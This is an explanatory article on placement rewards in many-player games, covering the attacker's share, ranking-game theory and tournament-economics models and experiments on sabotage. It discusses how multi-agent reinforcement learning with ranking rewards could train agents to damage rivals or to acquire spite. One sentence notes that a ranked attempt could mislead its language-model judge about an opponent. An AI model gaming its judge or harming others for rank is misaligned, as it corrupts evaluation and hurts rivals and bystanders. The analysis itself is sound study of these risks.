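# Placement rewards in many-player competition and the incentive to damage rivals

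## Placement rewards and how they differ from two-player win-or-lose rewards

A placement reward depends only on the place in which a player finishes. A sprinter who wins by a metre gets the same gold medal as one who wins by a centimetre. Placement rewards are common in sport, promotion contests inside firms, sales competitions and the training of game-playing computer programs. With two players, a placement reward amounts to a win-or-lose reward. With three or more, a player can still move up either by doing better or by making others do worse, but the benefit of harming a rival may go to someone other than the player who did the harm.

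The usual setting for placement rewards is a free-for-all, a game of three or more players without fixed teams. A battle royale is a free-for-all in which players drop out until one remains. Commercial video games of this type put dozens or hundreds of people inside a shrinking safe area. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version for AI agents, in which four agents fight in an arena while a toxic zone closes in from the edge and covers everything within five minutes. The last survivor ranks first, and the other players rank higher the later they drop out.

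### Prize schedules

A prize schedule lists the rewards v(1), v(2), ..., v(n) for finishing first, second and so on down to last among n players. In *On Strictly Competitive Multi-Player Games*, Brandt, Fischer and Shoham (2006) formalized contests with such schedules as ranking games. In their definition, a higher place is never worth less than a lower one, first is worth strictly more than last, and each player is indifferent to where the others finish. They scale the rewards so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Here are three schedules for four players on that scale.

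| Schedule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal-step | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Single-loser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A winner-take-all schedule rewards only first place, so a player's expected reward is the probability of finishing first. *Winner-Take-All Games* (2017) gives sales contests and patent races as examples. In an equal-step schedule, each place gained is worth the same, and the reward equals the share of rivals who finish behind. The round-robin version of *ArenaRL* (2026), a method that trains language-model agents by ranking several attempts at one task, uses this schedule, scoring each attempt by the fraction of the others it beats. A single-loser schedule punishes only last place, as in a round of musical chairs.

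Real placement rewards can be lopsided. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020), which reports on training a program for four-player Japanese mahjong, describes the points awarded by the online platform Tenhou. A player at 10 dan, the platform's top numbered grade, gets 60 points for first place, 30 for second and nothing for third, and loses 180 for fourth. This gives the player far more reason to avoid last place than to pursue first.

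All three schedules in the table make the game constant-sum, meaning the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Exactly one player fills each place, so the total is always v(1) + v(2) + ... + v(n). The game is zero-sum when that total is zero. Subtracting the average prize from every entry always makes the total zero, and it doesn't change any player's preferences among outcomes. Winner-take-all, for example, becomes 3/4, -1/4, -1/4, -1/4.

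The argument holds only if every player has the same reward schedule. On Tenhou, a 7-dan player loses 135 points for last place and a 10-dan player loses 180, so the total at a table that seats both can be -45 or -90, depending on which of them comes last. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) gives a three-player case in which two players want only to be first while the third is just as happy with second. The rewards add up to 1 in some rankings and 2 in others, and no rescaling makes the total constant. Ties can also change the total, unless the tied players divide the prizes for the places they jointly occupy.

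### What two players settle and three leave open

With two players, the only schedule on this scale is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* why this makes such games convenient. By the minimax theorem, each player has an optimal strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees a certain expected reward whatever the opponent does, so in principle neither needs to adapt to the other. Helping oneself and hurting the opponent also have the same effect on reward, since lowering the opponent's chance of winning by 0.1 raises one's own by 0.1.

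The attacker's share is the part of a victim's lost reward that goes to the player who did the damage. In a two-player constant-sum game, the attacker's share is always the entire loss.

Suppose that Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan are on course to finish in that order, but one of the others cripples Ann so badly that she comes last. Ben, Cat and Dan each move up a place. Ann loses a reward of 1 under any of the three schedules, and because the sum is constant, the others gain 1 between them. Under winner-take-all, Ben gets all of it. Under the single-loser schedule, Dan gets all of it because he escapes last place. Under equal-step, each of the three gets a third. This division is the same whoever attacked Ann. If it was Cat, she gains a third under equal-step and nothing under the other two schedules, where any risk she took benefits only Ben or Dan.

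The constant sum therefore guarantees that someone gains what the victim loses, but it doesn't determine who. Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that any game becomes constant-sum if one adds a dummy player who has only one action and absorbs whatever the others gain or lose. Brandt and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of strict competition loses its meaning beyond two players. Knowing that a game is zero-sum is enough to describe the whole structure of interests in chess, but it settles rather little about a free-for-all.

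Zero-sum games with more than two players leave room for cooperation. In a three-player game, two players can both gain at the expense of the third, although all three cannot gain at once. Hughes and colleagues introduced the term "alliance dilemma" for situations in these many-player games where two players would gain by cooperating against a third, but each is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation or afraid of being the only one to cooperate.

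A free-for-all can also contain a kingmaker, a player who can no longer win but can determine who does. In *Colosseum RL*, Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) note that such positions arise even in three-player tic-tac-toe. Brandt and colleagues give a simpler example. Alice, Bob and Charlie each decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero. Suppose Bob raises his hand and Alice does not. If Charlie keeps his hand down, Alice wins, and if he raises it, Bob wins. Charlie loses either way, so winner-take-all rewards give him no reason to prefer either choice.

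### Rewards that resemble placement rewards

Three other kinds of reward appear in competitive games, and the behaviour they produce is easy to mistake for an effect of ranking.

The first is a reward for score margin. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training teams of agents, rewards a team at each step for the change in its average health minus the change in the enemy's. Further damage to a side that is already certain to lose still increases this reward. It would earn nothing under a placement reward, because the ranking would not change. (*TABX* also gives 1 for a win and -1 for a loss at the end, which is a placement reward.) In mahjong, the two kinds of reward can favor different choices. A game on Tenhou lasts 8–12 rounds, and accumulated round scores determine the final ranking. Li and colleagues observe that a leader late in the game may deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed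 player win a round to protect first place. In the last round, their own program does not declare a winning hand that would still leave it in last place, whereas a player rewarded for points would declare it.

A direct reward for kills or damage goes further, since it rewards harm regardless of the effect on the ranking. In *FightLadder* (2024), a set of two-player fighting games for training agents, the reward at each step is the health the opponent has lost, multiplied by a weight, minus the health the agent has lost, plus a bonus at the end. The weight controls how aggressive the trained agents become. It defaults to 1 in two of the five games, which makes the step reward an ordinary margin, and to 3 in the others, where a point of damage dealt counts as much as three points of damage avoided. The stated objective in *ROAR*'s free-for-all is to be the last survivor, but the score that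 agents receive combines opponents defeated with survival time, so a kill can raise an agent's score without improving anyone's place. If an agent hunts its rivals under a reward like this, its behavior is poor evidence about what it would have learned from ranking alone, because the reward directly favors kills.

Finally, a game can reward players for their own results. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) describes a simulated world with many agents, where the simplest default reward is -1 for dying and 0 otherwise. Everyone can survive, so the game is not constant-sum, and an agent gains no reward directly from a neighbour's death. It may still benefit indirectly where agents compete for the same food or ground. In the version of the board game Blokus that Shmakov and colleagues provide, agents earn reward for the territory they control, and any square one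 player occupies is unavailable to the others.

Many rewards combine placement with other measures of performance. The same collection includes Tron, in which players leave walls behind them and try not to crash. Players receive 1 for each move survived, -1 for a crash and 10 for an untied first place. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) combines race time with a bonus for the winner, so its agents can earn similar rewards even when some race better than others.

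### Sabotage, spite and third parties

Sabotage is a costly act that lowers a rival's performance to improve one's own result. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics of sabotage, quotes an early definition by the labour economist Edward Lazear: "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". The survey adds that the saboteur expects a material benefit, which distinguishes sabotage from punishment, typically a response to a breach of a norm, and from plain nastiness. Cheating and sabotage overlap. A boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves does both, while a runner who takes drugs only cheats.

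In the basic model of the survey, a contestant's payoff is the loser's prize, plus the probability of winning times the gap between the two prizes, minus the cost of effort and sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler reason that sabotage improves the saboteur's chances because the winning probabilities add up to 1. That is strictly true only with two contestants. With more, the probability the victim loses goes to all the remaining contestants, and the saboteur may get very little of it. The model, which belongs to the tournament tradition of Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, also subtracts the cost of sabotage directly from the contestant's payoff, whereas the time, health and ammunition that a game-playing agent with a pure placement reward spends on an attack affect its reward only through their effect on its place.

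A competitor can do targeted damage, which harms one chosen rival, or general damage, which harms all rivals at once. A male satin bowerbird does targeted damage when it wrecks a neighbour's decorated bower. An employee whose firm grades its staff against one another does general damage by keeping useful information from the whole office.

Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to make someone else worse off. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton use the word more narrowly, for a terminal preference for frustrating other people's preferences, meaning one held for its own sake. This narrower sense is called "spite for its own sake" here. Sabotage should stop once harm can no longer improve the saboteur's result, but spite for its own sake would continue.

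The phrase "third parties" also covers two different groups. An uninvolved rival is a ranked player who is neither the attacker nor the target of an attack. An outsider is someone whom the contest affects but does not rank. Soup companies compete for sales rather than places, but their market has both groups. Progresso once ran advertisements stressing that 95 of Campbell's soups contained monosodium glutamate, and Campbell's American soup sales fell by 4–5%. Any other soup company was an uninvolved rival and could pick up some of the customers Campbell's lost. The people who eat soup were outsiders. The constant sum includes the uninvolved rival's gains and losses but not the outsider's, so a contest can be zero-sum among its players and still do outsiders a great deal of harm or good.

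### The central question

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by more reward than expected. Over many games, this pushes it towards whatever behaviour yields the highest total reward on average, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less. If damaging a rival tends to precede a better finishing place, the agent will tend to learn to do damage, even without any concept of harm.

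This can happen only where the ranked players can affect one another. *ArenaRL* ranks separate attempts that don't interact, so none can spoil another. To keep entrants that are ranked together from interacting, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it has no intrinsic interest in how well its opponents do.

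Where ranked players do meet, ranking objectives may reward harming others in ways that two-player zero-sum training does not. Adding competitors does not necessarily make harm more rewarding, because two-player training already gives the attacker everything the victim loses. Any difference must come from the options that several rivals create. A player can choose whom to attack, join another player's attack, or leave the attack to an uninvolved rival. There can also be a kingmaker, a player who can decide the result with no reward of their own at stake, a role that does not exist in two-player games.

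*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that competitive multi-agent training selects for undesirable dispositions, and Macé and colleagues suggest that developers avoid selecting agents by relative performance in multi-agent tasks. They worry that an agent could come to value harming others for its own sake, and carry that preference into situations where agents are not ranked. A placement reward does not contain this preference, since by definition it makes each player indifferent to where the others finish. Whether selection on such a reward can still produce the preference is a harder question than whether sabotage increases a player's reward.

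## How much a placement reward pays for damaging a rival

Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan were on course for known places, so the prize schedule determined who would gain from Ann's fall. Players rarely know their final places when they decide whether to attack. Suppose instead that they are equally strong and every finishing order is equally likely. The attacker's share is then the same simple value under every prize schedule.

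### The attacker's share among equal players

Suppose n equally matched players compete for prizes that total V, so each expects a reward of V/n. One player then damages another without weakening itself, and the victim's expected reward falls by L. The total is still V, so the other n - 1 players gain L between them. They are still equally matched, and the reward doesn't depend on who carried out the attack, so each gains L/(n - 1). The attacker therefore gains the victim's whole loss with two players, a third of it with four, and about 1% of it with a hundred.

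The prize schedule changes the size of the victim's loss, L, but not how it divides among the other players. If an attack on one of four equal players makes the victim certain to finish last, the victim loses 1/4 under winner-take-all, 1/2 under equal-step and 3/4 under the single-loser schedule. The attacker gains a third of the victim's loss, or 1/12, 1/6 and 1/4 respectively.

Under winner-take-all, removing one equal rival raises the attacker's chance of winning from 1/n to 1/(n - 1).

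| Players | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 | 33.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01% | 0.01 | 1.01% |

In the last row, 98 uninvolved rivals gain as much as the attacker, so everyone has a reason to leave the attack to somebody else. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of lobbying, concludes that this kind of benefit to others makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

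*Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) shows that a contest with equal steps and no ties splits into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players. The player who finishes behind in each pair loses the value of one step. A victim that collapses loses to all n - 1 opponents, so the attacker shares the gain with the other n - 2. The attacker would have finished ahead of an equal rival half the time anyway, so removing that rival is worth half a place on average, however many players there are.

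If the surviving players in a battle royale are equally matched, removing one rival under winner-take-all adds 0.01 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning when a hundred players remain, 1.1 points when ten remain and 50 points when two remain. Under an equal-step schedule, a removal is worth half a place at every stage. This is because the attacker gets a larger share of the places the victim loses as the field shrinks, but the victim has fewer places left to lose. Under a single-loser schedule, the first elimination decides who comes last, so later attacks gain the attacker nothing.

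### Damage to every rival at once

In a large field, an attacker gains only a small share of what a targeted attack takes from its victim, because uninvolved rivals collect most of it. If an attack damages all the rivals, the attacker gains everything they lose, because the total reward is constant and no other player can gain. With four players, an attack that cuts each rival's chance of winning from 25% to 20% raises the attacker's chance from 25% to 40%. With a hundred players, taking a tenth of a percentage point from each of the 99 rivals raises the attacker's chance from 1% to 10.9%.

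In the cases in between, an attack does equal damage to k of the rivals and misses the others. The attacker splits what the damaged rivals lose equally with the players it missed, so its share is 1/(n - k). Missing one rival halves the attacker's share, because that rival gets the other half.

Players who differ in position can divide the loss much less evenly. Rosner and Tamir, in *Race Scheduling Games*, give an example with computing jobs that share machines. Each player controls one job and wants first to finish ahead of its competitors, and second to finish early. All the jobs on a machine finish together, after a time equal to their combined length. Five players with jobs of length 3 compete with one another. Three of them share a machine and finish at time 9. The other two share a second machine with a job of length 4 from a different competition, and finish at time 10. They tie for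 fourth and fifth place, so each has a rank of 4.5.

One of the two trailing players now moves its job to the machine with the three leaders, where all four jobs then finish at time 12. The player that moved finishes two units later, but its rank improves from 4.5 to 3.5 because it now ties with the three players it has slowed down. If it cared only about its own finishing time, it would have stayed where it was. The three former leaders each drop from a rank of 2 to 3.5, a combined loss of 4.5 places. The attacker gains one of these places. The other 3.5 go to the rival it left behind, which now finishes first, at time 7, because its machine is less crowded. The job of length 4, which is not part of this competition, also finishes three units sooner.

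In a large field, a player therefore gains a lot from damaging all rivals, provided that one act can reach everyone. Attacking 99 rivals separately means repeating the effort 99 times. Withholding something that everyone needs, such as information, takes much less effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that some Microsoft employees did this.

### Losses that leave the ranking unchanged

Damage that lowers every player's performance equally, including that of the player who causes it, doesn't change anyone's placement reward. For example, a headwind that slows every runner by ten seconds leaves the finishing order the same. Hughes and colleagues note that every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient, which means that no player could do better without another doing worse. By this standard, a race in which all the runners run slowly is as efficient as one in which they all break records.

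This indifference also determines how much damaging a rival is worth compared with improving one's own score. Suppose that all n players are equal and that a player's place depends on its score plus some luck. Lowering every score by one small unit changes nobody's expected reward, so what a player loses when its own score drops by one unit must equal what it gains when all n - 1 rivals drop by one unit. Lowering every rival's score by a unit is therefore worth as much as raising one's own by a unit. Since each rival contributes equally to that gain, lowering a single rival's score by a unit is worth 1/(n - 1) as much.

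With a hundred equal players, damaging one chosen rival is a better use of a player's effort than self-improvement only if it takes less than 1/99 of the effort of an equal improvement. A placement reward therefore gives a player much less reason to target one rival than it does in two-player training. Damaging all rivals at once is still worth as much, relative to self-improvement, as damaging the only opponent is with two players.

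A player may also accept some damage to itself. In the scheduling example, the attacker slowed itself by two units and three rivals by three, and came out ahead. Rosner and Tamir calculate how much time such behaviour can waste across the whole system. They compare the schedule that finishes the last job soonest with stable schedules, in which no player can do better by moving its job alone. When players care only about their own finishing times, there is always a stable schedule that matches the best possible one. When they race, even the best stable schedule can take up to 1.8 times as long on three identical machines. (Some of these races have no stable schedule at all.)

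Destruction that eliminates every player at once produces a tie. If tied players split the prizes, each receives V/n, which is what equally strong players already expected. A weaker player expected less, so they would gain by ending the match this way.

The same reasoning applies to outsiders, because a placement reward doesn't depend on their welfare. Harming an outsider does not in itself improve the player's place, so a player with a pure placement reward has no reason to put effort into causing such harm or avoiding it. If one route to a higher place is slightly faster than another but damages bystanders, the player still does better by taking it, however great the damage. We should therefore expect harm to outsiders where it is an easy by-product of moving up, but not where it would lose the player more places than it gains.

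War rarely has a ranking, but it is an extreme case of harm as a by-product. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention the scorched-earth strategy, in which retreating troops burn crops and trees to deny the advancing army supplies. The people who lived on those crops lose them too. The two also note that sabotage in less violent contests can hurt the spectators of a sport or the voters in an election.

Competition can also benefit outsiders. Goldberg and colleagues observe that spectators enjoy a hard-run race and that research contests such as the DARPA Grand Challenge, run by an American defence research agency, advance research. A placement reward is the same whether competition benefits or harms outsiders. Which it does depends on what moves a player up the ranking.

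### What mathematicians have proved about ranking games

The value 1/(n - 1) depends on the assumption that players are equal and does not follow from ranking alone. This is because ranking games, as Brandt and colleagues define them, let the players' actions determine the places in any way, so they include every possible means of attack.

Their main results concern how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. With two players, a standard method called linear programming finds one efficiently. With three or more, the problem is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in two-player games in general, including those in which the players' interests partly coincide. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for such games and have strong reasons to doubt that one exists. The result holds for every prize schedule.

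The proof for winner-take-all shows how little a ranking restricts the players' incentives. Brandt and colleagues start from a two-player game in which each player either succeeds or fails, leaving out games in which both might succeed at once because these are easy to solve. They then add a third player who has only one available action and who wins whenever the other two both fail. This produces a three-player ranking game, but the third player has no decisions to make, so the first two face the same incentives as before. The first two might be bitter rivals or might share an interest in avoiding certain outcomes, and we can't tell which just from knowing that all three care only about their own place.

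A player's security level is the expected reward it can guarantee even if all the others conspire against it. In a two-player ranking game, this equals its equilibrium reward, so the player loses nothing by playing safe. But Brandt and colleagues construct a three-player, winner-take-all game in which one player with two actions wins in every equilibrium but can guarantee only a 50% chance of winning. Under winner-take-all, the equilibrium reward of a player with k actions can be at most k times its security level. Under schedules that give partial credit for middle places, the ratio has no limit. A player in a free-for-all can therefore lose a great deal if its rivals combine against it, even when none of them could threaten it alone.

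The derivation of the attacker's share also assumes a common prize schedule. Brandt and colleagues show that when players value places differently, the total reward can lie anywhere between 1 and n - 1. The victim of an attack can then lose more or less than the other players gain in total.

Goldberg and colleagues study a much narrower class of games. Each action has a cost and produces a score, and the players finish in order of their scores. No player can change another's score, which makes some of the games easier to solve. For games without ties, they give efficient methods for two players, and for any number of players with equal-step prizes.

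Their work also shows that ranking can waste resources without any sabotage. In one example, two players compete for a prize worth 1, and an extra effort costs slightly less than 1/2. Each player is better off making the effort whatever the other does. Both therefore make it and tie, and each receives half the prize minus a cost of nearly half. If neither had made the effort, each would have received half the prize with no cost to subtract. Someone gets the prize whatever the players achieve, so the effort brings them no joint gain. The loss appears only because the model subtracts the cost of effort from each player's payoff. Under a pure placement reward, the total would be 1 in both cases.

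### When an attack pays

A player can have an incentive to damage rivals only if it has some way to affect them. Players have no such means in the games of Goldberg and colleagues or in those of Alpern and Howard's *Winner-Takes-All Games* (2017). In Alpern and Howard's games, each player chooses only the probability distribution of its own score, and its payoff is the probability that this score is the best. These games are constant-sum, but a player can make the others lose only by outscoring them.

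The ranking in *ArenaRL* (January 2026) is also of this kind. In the main comparison of tournament formats, it covers eight attempts by one model at the same task. Another language model reads two attempts together, including their reasoning and tool use, and scores both. It then does so again in reverse order, because such judges tend to favour one position. A small tournament turns these comparisons into a ranking with equal-step rewards.

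These attempts have rivals and a prize gap, but they can affect each other only through the judge. An attempt could in principle contain text that misleads the judge about its opponent, which would be a form of sabotage. Otherwise, the only way to rank higher is to do the task better. The rewards in a group always average one half, so they would not show whether all eight attempts had improved or deteriorated together. To measure progress, *ArenaRL* uses comparisons with fixed baseline answers. On a set of travel-planning tasks, judges preferred the trained agent to the baseline in 41.8% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, compared with 16.4% and 17.2% for two methods that score each attempt on its own. The judges were again language models, but the difference is large, and it suggests that ranking can improve performance considerably when attempts have no practical way to harm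 rivals.

Prizes must also differ by place. If first and last place are worth the same, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, every player's best choice is to make the least effort available, and no one has a reason to attack. The attack must also have some chance of moving the attacker up to a place with a larger prize.

Finally, the gain from an attack has to exceed its cost. Chowdhury and Gürtler include in the cost the effort of sabotage, the trouble of hiding it and the punishment for getting caught. In their model, the gain is the increase in the probability of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the losers' prizes. Suppose the winner of a sales contest receives $1,000 more than everyone else. If all contestants are equally likely to win, knocking out one rival is worth $500 with two contestants, $83 with four and about 10 cents with a hundred. An attack that costs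 $50 is worthwhile with up to four contestants and breaks even with five.

For an agent with a pure placement reward, the only downside of an attack is the harm it may do to the agent's own place. In a winner-take-all game with n equal players, an attack that is certain to eliminate one rival but may also eliminate the attacker improves the attacker's chance of winning only if the risk to the attacker is below 1/n. That limit is 50% against a single opponent and 1% in a game of a hundred players.

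## Prize gaps and sabotage in tournament theory

In the sales contest, the winner received $1,000 more than everyone else, and an attack became less worthwhile as the number of contestants grew. If the firm doubled the prize, it would double both the value of knocking out a rival and the gain from selling more. In tournament economics, the branch of labour economics concerned with pay by rank, economists study how large the gap between prizes should be given both effects. The standard model has only two contestants.

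### Why a firm might pay by rank

Economists usually expect competition to push workers' pay towards the value of what they produce, but a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president without a matching jump in skill. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained this by treating the president's salary as a prize. On this view, the firm pays that salary largely because the chance of winning it makes everyone below the president work harder.

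In their model, two identical workers each choose a level of effort, e, at a cost C(e) that rises more steeply as effort increases. (Lazear and Rosen had in mind investment in skill over a whole career, but the mathematics is the same.) A worker's output is effort plus luck. The firm sees only output, so it can't tell effort from luck. The worker with the higher output receives W1 and the other receives W2, however narrow the margin.

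If P is the probability of winning, a worker's expected payoff is

W2 + P × (W1 − W2) − C(e).

A little extra effort pays off only when it changes who wins, which happens when the two workers would otherwise have been almost level. How often that happens depends on luck. Let g be the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck, so that g(0) measures how common near-ties are when both work equally hard. If g(0) is 0.1, an extra tenth of a unit of output raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point. Each worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it is expected to win. Because the workers are identical, they settle at the same effort, where

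C′(e) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, the cost of one more small unit. The right side is the prize gap times g(0), the density of the luck difference at zero. Only the gap between the prizes appears in the condition, so raising both prizes by $1,000 might attract more people to the job but wouldn't make anyone in it work harder. If luck plays a larger part, g(0) is smaller and the firm needs a wider gap to get the same effort. If luck plays almost no part, the model breaks down, because the worker who was slightly ahead would win nearly every time and there may be no pair of effort levels from which neither would want to move.

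Suppose the firm sells each unit of output for V. Effort is efficient when its marginal cost equals V, since further work would cost the worker more than the output is worth. A piece rate of V per unit leads workers to choose this level of effort. A tournament with a prize gap of V/g(0) does too, because the right side of the condition then equals V. Lazear and Rosen argue that competition between firms leads to this gap. A firm with a wider gap would induce too much work, and a competitor could hire away its workers by offering a narrower gap that cut their effort costs by more than their expected pay.

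Suppose effort e costs e²/2, so that its marginal cost is e, output is worth 1 per unit, and g(0) is 0.1. The best prize gap is then 10. Both workers choose an effort of 1, and their combined output of 2 pays for a winner's prize of 6 and a loser's prize of -4. Each worker in effect earns 1 and then wins or loses 5 with equal probability. The surplus per worker, the value of output minus the cost of effort, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A piece rate gives the same surplus without the gamble.

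A firm therefore needs some other reason to prefer a tournament. Lazear and Rosen's reason is that a tournament can cost less to run, because ranking two people requires less information than measuring what each has produced. A salesperson's output is easy to count, so firms can pay commission. An executive's effect on profits is much harder to isolate, but colleagues may still be able to tell which of two executives is better. Ranking also cancels out shocks that hit all workers equally, such as a recession. In the working paper of the same title, Lazear and Rosen (1979) showed that the equivalence with piece rates holds for any number of contestants.

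### The same gap pays for damage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered workers who can also harm one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Dye, who raised the problem in 1984, and Lazear as the first economists to model sabotage in contests.

Give each worker a second choice, s, which lowers the other's output by s units. With only two contestants, destroying a unit of the rival's output improves a worker's chances as much as producing one more, so the condition for sabotage has the same right side as the condition for effort:

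marginal cost of sabotage = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

A firm can't increase the reward for effort without increasing the reward for sabotage by the same amount. Workers do less sabotage than productive work only if sabotage is harder for them, for example because they have to hide it.

Suppose that s units of sabotage cost 4s²/2, four times as much as the same amount of effort. With a gap of 10, each worker still chooses an effort of 1 but also does 0.25 units of damage. The rival's sabotage reduces each worker's average output to 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 for the cost of effort and 0.125 for the cost of sabotage leaves a surplus of 0.125, a quarter of what it was without sabotage. Neither worker gains from the sabotage, because both do the same damage and each still wins half the time.

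| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output after sabotage | Cost to the worker | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.056 | 0.169 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The possibility of sabotage lowers the best gap from 10 to 6. At 12, the contest uses up everything it produces.

In this example, narrowing the gap from 10 to 6 lowers output from 0.75 to 0.45, and the change is worthwhile only because the workers' costs fall by more. If sabotage responds more strongly to the gap than effort does, a narrower gap can also raise output, although Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, cautions that this is not guaranteed. Amegashie also describes his own two-stage contest model, in which players respond to a growing prize with more effort up to a certain point and with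 only more sabotage beyond it. In such a contest, trimming a very large prize would not reduce productive effort. In a model by Chen, by contrast, the amount of sabotage doesn't depend on the prize gap, but Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this requires very restrictive assumptions.

The size of the prize gap matters in these models because workers weigh it against costs that don't depend on their rank. If a game-playing agent is rewarded only for placement and there are only two possible places, doubling the gap doubles the value of every improvement in its chances, so its best action stays the same. A smaller gap would discourage the agent from attacking only if it also had to weigh the prize against something else, such as a separate penalty for attacks.

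### Compressing the prizes or dropping the contest

Personnel managers had long defended fairly equal pay by arguing that it reduces disharmony. Lazear found this far from obvious, since better workers might resent it. He argued for compressing pay because doing so weakens the incentive to sabotage. When a firm rewards workers by comparing them with one another, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some compression is efficient within the group it compares.

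The drawback of compression is lost effort. In the example, the efficient effort is 1, but workers facing the best available gap supply only 0.6. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Drago and Turnbull (1991) drew a more radical conclusion from this. They proposed that a firm should motivate its workers without a tournament when sabotage is a serious threat.

How persuasive this argument is depends on how easily workers can do damage. If sabotage costs c times as much as effort in the example, the best gap is 10 × (c − 1)/(c + 1). The gap is 8 when c is 9, 3.3 when c is 2, and zero when c is 1. In the last case, each worker would destroy as much as the other produced, so a prize of any size would only add to their costs.

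Drago and Turnbull's advice to drop the contest also has merit when sabotage costs the firm a lot. At the best gap of 6, the tournament gives a surplus of 0.225 per worker, compared with 0.5 from a piece rate, under which nobody gains from a colleague's failure. The tournament is the better choice only if measuring each worker's output would cost at least 0.275 more per worker than ranking them. Lazear and Rosen mention another alternative, a bonus for every worker whose output exceeds a fixed standard. It can provide the same incentive to work, and workers again gain nothing from a colleague's failure. But the firm would then have to judge output against an absolute level, which ranking was mainly meant to avoid. The advice to drop the contest is therefore most convincing for jobs like sales, where a tournament had the least to offer.

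A firm that can measure total output but not individual output could deter sabotage by adding a team bonus to the contest. Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019) study this combination in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*. In the two-worker example, suppose the firm gives each worker half of total output and halves the original prize gap to 5. An extra unit of effort now brings a worker 0.5 through the contest and 0.5 through the bonus, so effort returns to 1. A unit of sabotage still brings 0.5 through the contest but reduces the saboteur's bonus by 0.5, so it brings no net gain. The surplus returns to 0.5. In a larger team, each worker's share of total output is smaller, so the bonus does less to deter sabotage.

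Firms can also make sabotage harder. In the example, raising the cost of sabotage from four to nine times that of effort increases the best surplus from 0.225 to 0.356. Amegashie relates that before the American telephone company AT&T was broken up, its presidents usually came from its subsidiaries, because there seemed to be more sabotage among people competing inside the head office. There is some evidence that contestants respond to the cost of sabotage. Amegashie describes a study by Balafoutas and colleagues of 1,422 fights at judo world championships. After a rule change in 2009, fighters effectively lost less by breaking up an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way, and they did so considerably more often. In a laboratory contest he also reviews, participants did less sabotage when the others could see who was responsible.

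### Widening the gap in the laboratory

Employees who sabotage their colleagues try to hide it, so most of the direct evidence on prize gaps comes from experiments. For *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and placed them in groups of four. In the main version, one member acted as the principal, who set the total wage for the other three at 300 or 600 and picked one of five prize gaps, from 0 to 192. Each of these three agents then chose an amount of effort, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, which lowered the output of both other agents. Sabotage cost 3.5 times as much as the same amount of effort. Output also depended on a random number between -60 and 60. The agent with the highest output won the larger prize. Each group played 30 rounds together.

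Each act of sabotage hit every rival, so a unit of sabotage improved an agent's chances as much as a unit of effort did, as in the two-player model. The table compares the levels of effort and sabotage the model predicts for self-interested agents with the changes Harbring and Irlenbusch estimated relative to a prize gap of zero, where the model predicts neither.

| Prize gap | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed change | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, observed change | Output, predicted | Output, observed change |
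|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | +7.1 | 4 | +4.4 | 6 | -1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | +13.4 | 8 | +5.3 | 12 | +2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | +17.6 | 12 | +6.4 | 18 | +4.9 |
| 192 | 56 | +20.9 | 16 | +8.2 | 24 | +4.7 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, as Lazear's theory implies. On average, each additional unit of gap raised effort by 0.110, against a predicted 0.292, and sabotage by 0.041, against a predicted 0.083, so sabotage came closer to the prediction. Because each unit of sabotage damaged two people, the extra sabotage cancelled about three-quarters of the extra effort. Output rose by only 0.030 per unit of gap, roughly a quarter of what the model predicts. The smallest prize brought slightly more sabotage than predicted and no detectable gain in output.

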